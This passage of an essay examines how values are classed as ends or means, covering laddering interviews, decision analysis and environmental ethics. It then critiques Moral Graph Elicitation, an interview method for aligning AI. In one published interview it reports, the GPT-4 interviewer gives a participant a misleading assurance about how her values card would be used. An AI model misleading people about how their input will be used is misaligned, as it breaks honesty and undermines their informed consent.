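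Schwartz found no evidence of this. Instead, the values grouped by motive. "Helpful" appeared among the values he classed as benevolence in 98 per cent of samples, "honest" in 94 per cent, and the noun "true friendship" in 65 per cent.

*Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), an earlier article from the same research programme, had reported the opposite, that the difference between terminal and instrumental goals did distinguish values in all samples. Schwartz later attributed such results to the format of the surveys. If people use a rating scale a little differently when they reach a second list, the items on each list will correlate with one another for that reason alone. He also cited a study by Weishut, who had asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, 16 of which appeared both as nouns and as adjectives. The teachers gave the two phrasings virtually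 the same ratings, and both phrasings appeared in virtually the same places on the map. Schwartz then dropped the division from his definition and called all values "goals".

This is good evidence that little changes when a researcher writes "honesty" instead of "honest". It is much weaker evidence about ends and means, because a map of correlations can't show that people value one thing for the sake of another. If people wanted wealth only for the power it brings, those who cared most about power would rate wealth highly too, and the two values would appear close together. Wealth did fall in the region for power in 95 per cent of samples, but the same would happen if people wanted both for their own sakes. Wealth was also one of the nouns, although Aristotle classed it as a means. To find out whether somebody values one thing as a means to another, a researcher has to ask about the connection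 between them.

### A ladder from a drink to a marriage

Market researchers ask about ends and means in an interview called "laddering". *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes the procedure and the theory behind it, which is that people choose products for the consequences of their attributes, and care about those consequences because of their personal values.

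The interviewer may begin by naming three brands and asking for an important way that two are alike but differ from the third. The respondent says which side of the difference they prefer. The interviewer asks, "Why is that important to you?", and then asks the same question about each answer. An interview typically lasts 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of respondents produce two or three of these chains of answers, called ladders, while the rest can't produce more than one.

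One respondent likes to drink a wine cooler, a light drink made with wine, when he gets home from work. He likes its full-bodied taste, and says that after working hard it feels good to drink something satisfying. When the interviewer asks why a satisfying drink is important, he answers: "Because it is. I just enjoy it." The interviewer then asks what he would drink if he had no cooler. He would probably have a light beer, but he finds it hard to stop drinking beer, whereas coolers fill him up. If he drinks into the evening he falls asleep early and misses his chance to talk to his wife after the children have gone to bed. He wants to talk to her in order to keep their relationship and their family life going. Reynolds and Gutman summarise his answers roughly like this, from the bottom of the ladder to the top:

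1. The drink has a full-bodied taste and less alcohol.
2. It fills him up, so it is easy to stop.
3. He consumes less alcohol.
4. He doesn't fall asleep.
5. He can talk to his wife.
6. They have a good family life.

If the man would have nothing to add to his sixth answer, the interviewer has found something he values as an end. But he also had nothing to add when he said that he just enjoyed the drink, and enjoyment, like Glaucon's harmless pleasures, is a familiar example of an end. Reynolds and Gutman treat that earlier answer as a block that the interviewer has to get past, and they leave the man's enjoyment out of the ladder.

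The interviewer got past it by changing the question from what the man liked about the cooler to why he preferred it to beer. A cooler leaves him awake to talk to his wife, which is a good reason to choose it over another drink he might enjoy just as much. But it doesn't follow that he enjoys coolers for the sake of his marriage.

An interviewer who expects every ladder to end in a personal value tends to keep asking until the respondent names one. Reynolds and Gutman demonstrate their analysis on 67 hypothetical ladders. Of these, 58 end in accomplishment, self-esteem, belonging or family life, and they treat the other nine as not having reached the level of values. But a respondent who stopped at "refreshing" may already have named something they value for its own sake.

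### Invented reasons and circular ones

Persistent questioning can also produce reasons that a person did not have before the interview. Another respondent sees no benefit in a cooler's carbonation and has "no particular reason" for liking it. The interviewer waits silently. The respondent then says that, come to think of it, carbonation makes the drink crisp and refreshing. From there the ladder leads to a reward for finishing a chore and finally to a sense of accomplishment. The silence may have given the respondent time to notice a real reason, or it may have been so awkward that the respondent made one up.

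Interviewers also ask about other people's motives when respondents can't explain their own. One respondent drinks coolers at friends' parties "just because they have them". The interviewer asks why the friends serve coolers, and the respondent guesses that they want to impress people and that this has to do with their self-esteem. Self-esteem then goes at the top of the respondent's ladder, although the respondent mentioned only the friends' self-esteem.

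Reynolds and Gutman report studies in which people were poor at recognising which considerations best explained their own brand preferences, and they advise researchers to be suspicious of self-report ratings. They present laddering as a better basis for understanding how people choose, but a ladder is also a self-report, so it would help to check it against behaviour. For example, if the man drinks coolers instead of beer so that he can talk to his wife, he should care less about which he drinks on evenings when she is away.

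Some people give circular reasons. A woman might say that she wants to belong to a group because it makes her feel better about herself, and that she wants to feel better about herself because it makes it easier to fit in. The regress argument allowed for such loops, and an interviewer can interpret them in two ways. The woman may value both things for their own sake while also finding each useful for the other, or she may have run out of things to say. Asking "why?" again will only produce the same answers. It would be better to ask whether she would still want to belong if it did nothing for her self-esteem, and whether she would still want self-esteem if it did nothing to help her fit in.

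A loop like this could easily be lost in the analysis. Researchers first classify each answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value. They then count how often one answer leads to another and draw a map that runs upward from attributes to values. In the wine-cooler example, no value leads to anything else. The map can also contain a chain that nobody gave. If several people connect A with B, and several others connect B with C, the map shows a path from A through B to C, even if everyone who mentioned A valued B as an end and everyone who mentioned C valued B as a means.

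### Keeney's question

Decision analysts ask almost the same question for a different purpose. Ralph Keeney argued in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people usually start from the available options but should start from their values, because options matter only as means to achieve values. Analysts who follow him take each objective a person mentions and ask, "Why is that important?" The objective is a "means objective" if the person answers with another objective, and a "fundamental objective" if they reply that it just is important.

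JPT's *Asset Management* applies the method to an oil pipeline. Minimising accidents matters because accidents can kill people and damage the environment. It also helps keep the pipeline running, which reduces repair costs and increases revenue. The fundamental objectives therefore concern loss of life, environmental damage, costs and revenue. The company should compare designs only on these, because including means objectives as well would count the same benefit twice. For example, if a better valve would prevent an accident that would kill one worker, crediting the valve with both one fewer accident and one fewer death would count that worker's life twice.

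*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists three questions that Clemen and Reilly's textbook *Making Hard Decisions* adds to Keeney's. "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from an end to its means. "What do you mean by that?" leads from an objective to its parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole. For example, protecting the pipeline's welders is part of protecting human life. An analyst who used only Keeney's question might record the welders' safety as a means to saving lives, and then leave it out of the evaluation.

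Costs and revenue belong among the fundamental objectives, even though money is the usual example of a mere means, because Keeney's distinction is relative to a decision. According to a summary of his book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an objective that is an end in one decision can be a means in another. The engineers who choose a valve can treat revenue as an end, while the company's directors may have to decide what the revenue is for. A fundamental objective is therefore something a person treats as an end in a particular decision, and even that person may not think it has final value.

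The question also works only on objectives that somebody has mentioned. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) report that people left to themselves often miss up to half of the objectives they later acknowledge to be important, even when a decision has significant consequences for them. An analyst who builds a hierarchy from a client's first thoughts may therefore leave out some of the client's ends. Showing clients a list of possible objectives would help, but some may then agree that an item is important merely because it is on the list.

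### Two answers to "why?"

"Why is that important?" can mean "What further end does it serve?" or "What about it makes it matter?" A patient who says she takes an antibiotic to clear an infection has answered the first question. A curator who says she looks after a dress because it was Diana's has answered the second, without naming anything she wants the dress for.

An interviewer who doesn't notice the difference could write "connection with Diana" on the next rung and ask why that is important. The dress would then appear on the ladder as a means, although the curator may value it for its own sake. Laddering is most likely to misclassify the things that conditionalists use as examples, because people explain why they value those things by mentioning something else.

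Even an interviewer who avoids this mistake learns only where the person stops giving reasons. A man may have no further reason for caring about his marriage, his grandfather's watch or a feeling of calm. His silence is the same in all three cases, although the watch seems to matter to him because of who owned it and the calm because of how it feels. To find out what the value depends on, the interviewer would have to ask whether he would still value the thing if its relations to other things changed but the thing itself did not, for instance whether he would accept an identical watch from a shop.

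### The geese, the toad and the marsh

Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, varies the relations in this way for wild animals and places. In the 1970s the Cape Barren goose, an Australian bird, was in danger of extinction, and protecting every breeding pair was very important. By the 1990s the geese were numerous enough to be a nuisance at times, and killing a few could even be better for the environment. A pair in the 1990s could have had the same intrinsic properties as a pair in the 1970s, so by Moore's definition the value that made each pair worth preserving in the 1970s was extrinsic.

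A follower of Moore might answer that the species has the intrinsic value, and that each pair matters as a means to the species' survival. This is plausible, so the geese example does not show that any pair had final value. Green replies that the value of a species also depends on its surroundings. The cane toad threatens many other species in Australia, but if it were instead the only predator of a beetle overrunning every environment on earth, its value would be immense.

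Green also finds an ambiguity in "non-instrumental" that O'Neill had missed when he separated the meanings of "intrinsic value" in nature. A marsh may be useless to people and still be a means to the survival of the birds that breed there. Someone who says that the marsh matters "for the birds" denies that it is merely a resource for humans without saying that it is valuable for its own sake. Green's table of examples therefore has separate columns for human and non-human ends and means. She places painting and fur coats among the extrinsic goods that humans value as ends, and lists diversity and, with a question mark, wilderness as means for non-humans. Her only candidates for intrinsic value are the good will and the biosphere, both with question marks.

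Green holds that most value in nature is extrinsic but objective, since a wetland would be good for its birds even if no human being cared about it. She contrasts this with the view that a wild river resembles a fur coat, which has value as an end only because people value it. If that were so, she argues, it would be natural to settle a dispute about the river by majority opinion or market demand, and if most people saw only a ditch full of leeches, they would not be overlooking any value. A survey may show that most people see a ditch, but on Green's view this does not prove them right.

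Green admits her account does not cover everything environmentalists care about. Rock formations and the deserts of Antarctica may contribute nothing to the health of the biosphere, and she suggests that people value such places as ends for their beauty. If so, their value depends on there being creatures who can appreciate that beauty. In *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, McShane defends the term "intrinsic value", which Green wanted to use more sparingly. She thinks the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value is critical to understanding the different ways people do and should care about things.

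### Relational values

Environmental researchers later added a third category, "relational values", to the intrinsic and the instrumental. The 2022 values assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, uses all three. Relational values concern people's relationships with nature, and with one another through nature, such as a family's attachment to the land it has farmed for generations. People with such an attachment would often deny that the land is merely useful to them, but they also do not think it matters apart from anyone's relationship with it.

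Some relational values, though not all, seem to be both final and extrinsic, the combination that Korsgaard said the usual contrast hides. A woman who looks after a wood that her grandfather planted may care about it for its own sake because he planted it, as an admirer of Diana may care about the dress. The wood's value to her is then final and extrinsic. Or she may value as an end the activity of looking after the wood, which includes both her and the wood. An intrinsicalist could say that the value of this larger whole is intrinsic, just as they could assign the dress's value to a state of affairs that includes the dress. Or she may keep the wood going mainly because her cousins come every winter to help her cut it, and she would otherwise lose touch with them. Her relationship with the wood is then a means to her relationship with them.

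Some final but extrinsic values also fall outside the new category. The donor who wants to protect an Antarctic valley because nobody has ever set foot in it holds an extrinsic value, since it depends on how the valley relates to people. But environmental researchers use "relational" for values that are about a relationship between people and nature, and the donor values the valley because people have had nothing to do with it.

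The difference affects how researchers should word their questions. The woman could strongly agree that "this wood is part of who I am" on any of the three interpretations, so a researcher could not tell from her agreement whether she values the wood as an end. An interviewer could learn more by asking whether she would still look after it if her cousins stopped coming, and whether she would swap it for an equally fine wood that a stranger had planted.

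## How Moral Graph Elicitation excludes merely instrumental aims

In 2023, the language model GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about what a chatbot should take into account when it answers difficult questions. The Meaning Alignment Institute designed the interviews to find out what people valued and to leave out whatever they valued merely as a means. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) call the method Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* The interviewer condenses each conversation into a short record called a values card. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and judgements make up a "moral graph", which the researchers hope developers will use to train AI models.

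### Criteria that are not merely instrumental

Klingefjord and colleagues first define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They credit the definition to Charles Taylor, a philosopher who held that people judge their options as noble or base, not only as more or less useful. A criterion counts as a value if it involves something that the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish" and that matters to them beyond the practical concerns of the choice.

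"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" gives the example of choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend. You might look for one that is open and that allows the intimacy you value. Only the second criterion passes the test, because being open has nothing to do with what you cherish.

Yet both criteria concern what the restaurant is good for. An open restaurant lets the friends have dinner, and an intimate one lets them talk freely. "Affords intimacy" seems to pass because it includes the end as well as the means. If the diner had said she looks for small tables and no music, her criterion would fail as stated, although she might choose the same restaurant for the same reason. An interviewer therefore has to find out why she wants small tables, rather than judge her first answer by its wording.

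In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their distinctions are "a bit vague", and they leave a proper defence of the intrinsic/instrumental distinction outside the scope of the paper. In *Two Things Oft Called Values* (Values-Based Data Science & Design), an early draft for his online textbook, Edelman had already doubted that anyone could systematically separate instrumental values from intrinsic ones. He proposed asking instead whether a person has one purpose in mind or expects many benefits without keeping track of them. In his story, a man is honest with a friend on Monday to get something off his chest. The conversation helps him in several ways he had not expected, and by Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships, without a particular outcome in mind.

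The story describes a familiar change, but having many benefits does not make something an end. Most people want money as a means, even though they want it for many purposes, including some they have not thought of yet.

### Attention as part of living well

The 2024 paper defines values more specifically, in terms of what people pay attention to. An "attentional policy" is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. It is a "constitutive attentional policy" if the person considers attending to it part of living well, not merely instrumental to the choice. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

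In Values-Based Data Science & Design, Edelman illustrates the difference with choosing breakfast at the supermarket. He considers its cost, how filling it is, how he will feel after eating it, and whether the taste will carry him away. He would think his life diminished if he never noticed how food tasted or made him feel, but not if he ignored how much it cost or how filling it was, so he counts only the first two policies as constitutive. The textbook's exercise on writing values cards applies the same idea to cycling fast through Berlin. Edelman watches the cars to avoid being hit, but he finds meaning in the blur of the trees and the glimpses of people's faces, so only these belong on a card.

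Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, explains the two kinds of policy by the judgements that lead people to adopt them. An instrumental judgement concerns cause and effect, as when someone speaks carefully at work because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. A constitutive judgement concerns parts and wholes. A woman who decides that honesty is part of any good friendship may have noticed that it has benefits, but she treats them as evidence that honesty and friendship belong together. Edelman suggests several questions for telling the two apart:

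1. Why is it wise to pay attention to this? A few reasons that all point to one result suggest an instrumental policy, while many unconnected reasons suggest a constitutive one.
2. If those reasons no longer applied, would you be glad to attend to something else?
3. Would you let a clone do it for you, or automate it?
4. While you are doing it, do you keep checking whether it is achieving the result?

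The questions work better together than separately. For example, someone who watches prices may give a dozen unconnected reasons for saving money, but she would probably be happy to let a clone compare prices for her. Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree with one another, but he gives no data, and his draft has only a placeholder where a sample interview should be.

The questions also classify a person's attention but not its purpose. A father who watches the road so that his children arrive safely would gladly let a reliable self-driving car do the watching. His watching is instrumental, but he values his children's safety for its own sake. An interviewer who discarded the policy of watching the road without asking what it was for would leave their safety off the card.

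### Reasons for the exclusion

Klingefjord and colleagues argue mainly that values are closer than preferences or goals to what people really care about. Preferences depend on which options people know about, and goals are often strategies for pursuing a value. Suppose a man wants a night shift only so that he can be home when his children are awake. If he asks a chatbot to help him find one and it knows his reason, it could suggest a job during school hours, which might suit him better. This is a good argument for finding out what a means is for, since people can often replace it with a better one.

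The researchers apply the same thought to over-optimisation, which happens when an AI system pursues its objective so hard that the results become harmful. They think this happens largely because goals and preferences are only proxies for what people care about. Leaving out merely instrumental aims should remove some of these proxies. But the text on a values card is also only a description of what someone cares about, and a system could follow it too literally. The researchers acknowledge that over-optimisation could still occur within the context where a value applies.

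In his 2021 draft, Edelman was more concerned with people whose circumstances force their choices. His example is Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because she sees no other way to feed her children. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour would record that she prefers this job. Edelman thinks her choice may show mainly that she is in a tough situation, and he would weight such choices differently when measuring welfare. A list of a scientist's constitutive policies would similarly leave out whatever she does merely to get tenure or collect citations.

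This seems right about tenure, but the exclusion puts people like Janet at a disadvantage. The poorer someone is, the more of her attention goes to prices, rent and bus times, and a record that leaves these out is less informative about what she needs. A chatbot can use values cards and still avoid this problem if it also learns about her circumstances from the conversation.

The researchers also expected more agreement once people looked beneath their slogans and political goals. In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* described an interview that would filter out collective goals and look beneath "bad values" such as white supremacy for a motive others could relate to, like protecting one's community. If someone supports a racist policy only because he thinks it will keep his street safe, the policy is a means and the interviewer can set it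 aside. But another racist may value his group's supremacy for its own sake. If the interviewer replaces that value with "protecting my community", she excludes a final value because it is bad, not because it is instrumental.

Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that values are hard to manipulate in this way: people learn what to pay attention to by living according to a value, so a rousing speech can't easily give them values they have never acted on. This supports asking for detailed attentional policies, but it doesn't favour constitutive policies over instrumental ones. A taxi driver knows from long practice what to watch for at a busy junction, and he may watch for it only to avoid a crash.

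### From an opinion to a values card

Participants in the trial chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, the parent of a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework asks how to make him behave. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Participants began by stating what ChatGPT should consider in its response, and the interviewer then drew on four strategies:

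- **Similar choices.** It usually begins by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value in question.
- **Underlying good.** If the participant gives a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- **The participant's history.** If the participant can't answer, it can ask about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one.
- **Role models.** If no such time comes to mind, it can ask about someone the participant admires for having the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

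Asking for the underlying good leads from a means towards an end, as the question "Why is that important to you?" does in laddering. The other strategies produce detail about how a person chooses, which could concern either means or ends. For example, a man asked about his own history might describe a careful search for the cheapest lawyer, which is a means.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, which reported the trial in October 2023, gives the example of a participant who thinks the girl should talk to a local religious leader. The reason behind this rule may be that she should have wise mentors in her life. The 2024 paper classes a similar criterion as non-instrumental and says that it came from a real participant. The criterion is whether the chatbot can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience, who can help her get perspective. As worded, these people are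 a means to perspective. The participant may well have thought that listening to one's elders is part of a good life, which would make the criterion constitutive, but the wording does not show whether they did.

Once the chatbot has identified a set of attentional policies, it is instructed to "sanity check" that they are constitutive and not merely instrumental. The paper describes this check in a single sentence, which doesn't specify whether the chatbot should ask the participant or judge silently. The paper omits the interview prompts for brevity and refers readers to the project's public repository.

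It also leaves open whether the chatbot drops a policy that fails or asks what the policy is for and records the answer. According to a footnote in the institute's 2023 report, a rule does not always have an underlying value, and when it has none, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. A participant can therefore finish with a card about a different subject from their original opinion.

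A separate prompt then turns the policies into a card with a title, a short summary and a list. Before showing the card to the participant, the software searches for an existing card that expresses the same value and, if it finds one, shows that instead. Two cards count as the same only if people following either would pay attention to exactly the same things. "Honesty" could thus produce several cards, such as one about matching claims to the evidence and another about noticing how one's words could mislead.

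### The conversation behind "Religious Adherence"

The paper includes one complete interview. The ideology prompt had rated this participant's opening answer the most ideological of the answers to the abortion question. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about a decision she had made based on these beliefs. She cited the commandment against killing, so the chatbot asked again, this time for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her.

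She then recalled that in college she had once thought she was pregnant. Although she was a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she attended to in such moments of reflection, she mentioned how others would feel, how scared and worried she had been, and her failure to consider the full outcome of her actions.

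The chatbot's next two questions are the best candidates for the check. It first asked whether attending to these things opened up new possibilities and helped her towards what she believed was the right path. She said it would if she remembered to look to the Bible for guidance. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said it did both.

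Neither question separates constitutive policies from instrumental ones. Someone who consults the Bible merely to feel confident would also answer yes. To test for this, the chatbot could have asked whether she would still consult it if it left her as uncertain as before. It asked nothing of the kind, and none of the questions in Edelman's 2021 draft appears in the conversation. GPT-4 may have carried out the check without asking her anything, in which case the transcript would not show it. The card, however, gives some reason to doubt that such a check was strict. Its summary is that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and it lists four policies:

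| Policy on the card | Closest remark by the participant |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | When Christians don't know what to do, the Bible will tell them |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | Consulting the Bible makes her more confident |
| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | Reading the Bible keeps Christians on the right path |
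| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions |

The last policy looks instrumental. A person who attends to the consequences of disobedience may be trying to avoid punishment or guilt, much as Edelman's careful speaker is trying to keep her job. A believer could instead think that facing the consequences of her sins is part of living well, but nothing in the interview shows that this participant thought so.

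The card also omits her concern for how others would feel, which seems at least as likely to be constitutive as anything on the list. She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing. This may be because the software had matched her with somebody else's card. If so, a policy could have ended up on her card without the chatbot checking it with her.

The chatbot asked whether the card reflected what she valued, and she answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. Encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, because the institute was collecting cards to train a single model for people of every outlook. She refused again, then finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing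 the card.

This is the only complete interview in the paper, but one conversation can't show how often GPT-4 failed to exclude instrumental policies. The researchers chose it to show that the method can elicit values from someone who begins with ideology.

### What the trial measured

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that finds participants for studies, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 links between them. Each link means that participants broadly agreed that one value is wiser than another in a particular context.

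Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants reached a values card. This is an achievement, since few people are used to describing their values as things they pay attention to. But the figure only measures whether people completed the interview, and it would be just as high if the check had approved every policy. It could also be high if the check worked perfectly, because the chatbot can reject an answer and keep asking until it gets an acceptable one. The paper does not report how many policies the check removed.

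After the process, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by it. One survey question was whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. But people care about many things as means, so a yes would not show that a value was final. A couple saving for a deposit on a flat, for example, care a great deal about their bank balance and might happily endorse a card about thrift. In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute also pointed out that no one had used a model trained on the results, and predicted that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences.

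Other results concern later steps. In a separate check of the matching process, 95 per cent felt that the card the software assigned to them represented them well. When participants saw their value beside one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, 89 per cent agreed that its position in the graph was fair. An appendix cites this figure as evidence that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, but a person can think the ranking fair and still prefer their own value.

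The evidence on ideology bears more directly on the exclusion step, because it concerns what the interview filters out. A language model was prompted to rate participants' opening messages from 1 to 5 for how ideological they were. Participants who began with slogans were as likely as anyone else to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the interview did not alienate them, but an ideological statement need not be instrumental. For example, the woman who called abortion murder seems to have valued life for its own sake from the start.

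The researchers also compared MGE with Collective Constitutional AI, in which people vote on one another's statements about how an AI should behave. They ran two such exercises with 300 Americans each, and MGE scored higher on every relevant survey question. But MGE also used an interview, cards and stories about people becoming wiser, so the comparison can't show how much excluding merely instrumental aims contributed.

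The institute had warned of a related problem in August 2023, that the chatbot might "lead the witness" and give people values that were not theirs. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, which describes the same kind of cards and graph, says that the interviewer double-checks that it is not planting values in people's minds or settling for one that merely sounds good. That would check whether a person really holds a value, but not whether they hold it as an end, so it would not rule out a sincere but instrumental aim such as the man's wish for a night shift.

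The researchers could test this directly by keeping the list of policies from before the check and comparing it with the finished card. They could then ask each participant whether they would still attend to the discarded items, and to the ones that survived, if doing so brought none of the usual benefits. They could also run half the interviews without the check. A choice like the restaurant dinner would work well because nearly everyone would begin with some plainly instrumental criteria, and the researchers could easily count how often "open" or "cheap" ended up on a card.

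## Which distinction the Moral Graph interview draws

To judge whether GPT-4 excluded the right policies, we need to know what "not merely instrumental" means. Klingefjord and colleagues explain the phrase in words that fit three different readings:

1. Final value: the person values something for its own sake. The phrase suggests this by itself, and they add that a value matters to the chooser "beyond the instrumental concerns of the choice itself".
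2. Intrinsic value: the person values something only for what it is like in itself. They write that people find it "intrinsically beautiful, good, or true".
3. Strong evaluation, Taylor's name for judging one's desires as higher or lower: the person looks up to something. They write of "something greater that the chooser wants to uphold, honor, or cherish".

All three concern how the person sees the thing, not whether it really is valuable.

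The intrinsic-value reading has the least support, because it doesn't fit the researchers' restaurant example. A restaurant "affords intimacy" to two friends partly because nobody they know is sitting at the next table, and an identical restaurant full of their colleagues would not. The phrase therefore describes a relation, yet Klingefjord and colleagues count it as a value. Their footnote also contrasts "intrinsic" with "instrumental", the pairing Korsgaard objected to, so they probably follow the older usage in which "intrinsically good" just means good for its own sake. A follower of Moore could reply that the intrinsic value belongs to the friends' closeness and not to the restaurant. That may be so, but none of the chatbot's four strategies would reveal whether a person values closeness for its intrinsic properties alone.

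### Strong and weak evaluation

Taylor (2012), in *What is human agency?*, asks what people attribute to themselves as responsible agents that they would not attribute to animals. The essay dates from the 1970s, and its publisher put it online in 2012. Taylor begins with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wants to be rid of that desire, she has a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire.

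Taylor distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires, weak and strong. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains them with the example of a man at the beach. He evaluates weakly when he picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry because he feels like it, not because vanilla is worthier. People also evaluate weakly when they work out which of two desires is more convenient to satisfy, or how to satisfy both. But if the man saw a child drowning, he would consider saving her worthier than finishing his ice cream, and he would rather be someone who wants to save her. This is strong evaluation, in which people class their desires as "virtuous and vicious", "noble and base" and so on.

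The difference shows when a desire disappears. If the man feels like strawberry tomorrow, today's preference for vanilla gives him no reason to choose vanilla again. But if he stopped caring about drowning children, he could not excuse himself by saying that he doesn't feel like it today. Taylor wrote that people who no longer felt the demands of respect and benevolence would be "insensitive or brutish or morally perverse". In his 1989 book *Sources of the Self*, which Meijer quotes, he described strong evaluations as standards whose validity does not depend on our desires or choices. These standards need not concern moral duties. A violinist who thinks it shallow to play only what sells is evaluating strongly, though she would wrong nobody by playing it.

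Suppose a woman in a bakery is choosing between a lemon tart and an almond croissant, and she wants the taste of lemon for its own sake. Her enjoyment is one of Glaucon's harmless pleasures, so she values it as an end. But her evaluation is weak, because she doesn't think lemon nobler than almond and wouldn't think less of herself if she chose the croissant tomorrow. An interviewer who kept only what people evaluate strongly would leave out the taste of the tart, although it is not a means to anything.

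People can also evaluate a means strongly. A monk may consider fasting nobler than feasting but fast only because it helps him pray. If he could pray equally well after a meal, he would eat. Ranking things by worth therefore does not reliably separate ends from means, although people also value many of the things they look up to as ends.

### Whether the definition is Taylor's

Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of values as non-instrumental criteria of choice seems to be their own, although they write, "This is Taylor's definition." Taylor was asking what makes someone a responsible agent, and he was classifying ways of evaluating desires, not criteria of choice. In Meijer's account, values are among the things that people can evaluate strongly, along with actions, emotions, characters and styles of life, so strong evaluation is not a definition of the word "value". Taylor's distinction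 between strong and weak evaluation also differs from the distinction between non-instrumental and instrumental, because the man who prefers vanilla evaluates weakly but doesn't want vanilla as a means.

Just before the definition, Klingefjord and colleagues describe Taylor's view more accurately, saying that people use values as a language for calling one option noble and another mundane. The definition leaves out this ranking and excludes only means. The ranking returns when they define a "meaningful choice" as one in which options "don't just have instrumental value" but can be higher or lower, noble or base. These contrasts repeat Taylor's almost word for word. This second definition seems to imply that anything that isn't merely instrumental must be noble or base, which isn't true of the lemon tart.

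Later work by the same group leans further towards strong evaluation. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that models of human values should separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community, from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions". A fondness for lemon is a taste, but people don't usually like lemon as a means to something else, so the reason for excluding it would have to be that it is trivial or passing. That reason is much closer to Taylor's distinction than to the one between ends and means.

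Edelman's breakfast example suggests otherwise, since he counted noticing how food tastes as part of living well. The two positions may be consistent, because noticing what one is eating could be part of a good life even if it doesn't matter whether one prefers lemon or almond. Taylor's list of contrasts also includes "more and less fulfilling", so someone who would think his life diminished if he never tasted his food may be evaluating strongly. Some ordinary pleasures therefore pass the test of whether attending to them is part of living well, but it isn't clear how many.

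### Five cases

The readings agree about a restaurant's opening hours and disagree about several other things that people care about:

| What the person cares about | Final value: for its own sake? | Intrinsic value: for its intrinsic properties alone? | Strong evaluation: as something higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant's being open | No | No | No |
| A pastry's taste | Yes | Yes, if what counts is how the tasting feels | Usually not |
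| A dead parent's watch | Yes, unless it is only a way to bring back memories | No | Usually yes |
| A craftsman's fine tool | Yes, if he prizes the tool itself | No, if he prizes it for how well it cuts | Only if he looks up to good workmanship |
| Honesty practised only to keep customers | No | No | No |

A daughter who treasures her father's watch would not accept an identical one from a shop, so she does not value it for its intrinsic properties alone. She would probably also think it cold of herself to throw the watch away, in which case she evaluates her attachment strongly, in Taylor's sense. But a man can cherish old slippers without believing it would be base to replace them. If cherishing something is enough to make it a value, the "something greater" reading is wider than Taylor's strong evaluation.

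As Kagan suggested, a fine chisel can count as an end even if the craftsman values it for its usefulness. Its value is then not intrinsic, because usefulness is extrinsic by Moore's definition. The craftsman may evaluate the chisel strongly if he regards careful work as a calling and the chisel as part of it, but not if he just likes the way it handles.

The shopkeeper may admire honesty in other people, but he gives correct change only so that customers will come back. An interviewer who heard only that he "always deals honestly" could easily record an admirable value that he doesn't have.

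### What an AI would lose

Suppose an AI assistant has little to go on except a record of a person's values, made using one of these readings.

If the record includes everything the person values as an end and nothing else, it leaves out the restaurant's opening hours and the shopkeeper's honesty. Omitting the opening hours does little harm, because an assistant that knows the friends want to have dinner together can work out that the restaurant must be open. Omitting the honesty matters more, because if the shopkeeper asked how to describe a faulty kettle to a tourist who would never return, nothing in his record would count against lying. The record would be accurate, but a developer would want the assistant to have learned honesty from someone else.

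A record limited to intrinsic value also leaves out the watch and the chisel. If a burglar took the father's watch, the assistant might order the same model and treat it as a full replacement. It would make the same mistake with heirlooms, wedding rings, family homes and much of what people would save from a fire.

If the record includes only what people evaluate strongly, the assistant will take account of the watch but not the pastry or many other harmless enjoyments. An assistant planning a retired man's week might fill it with volunteering and visits to his sister and leave no time for the crossword, which he does just for fun. He could tell the assistant about the crossword, but then the record would have added nothing.

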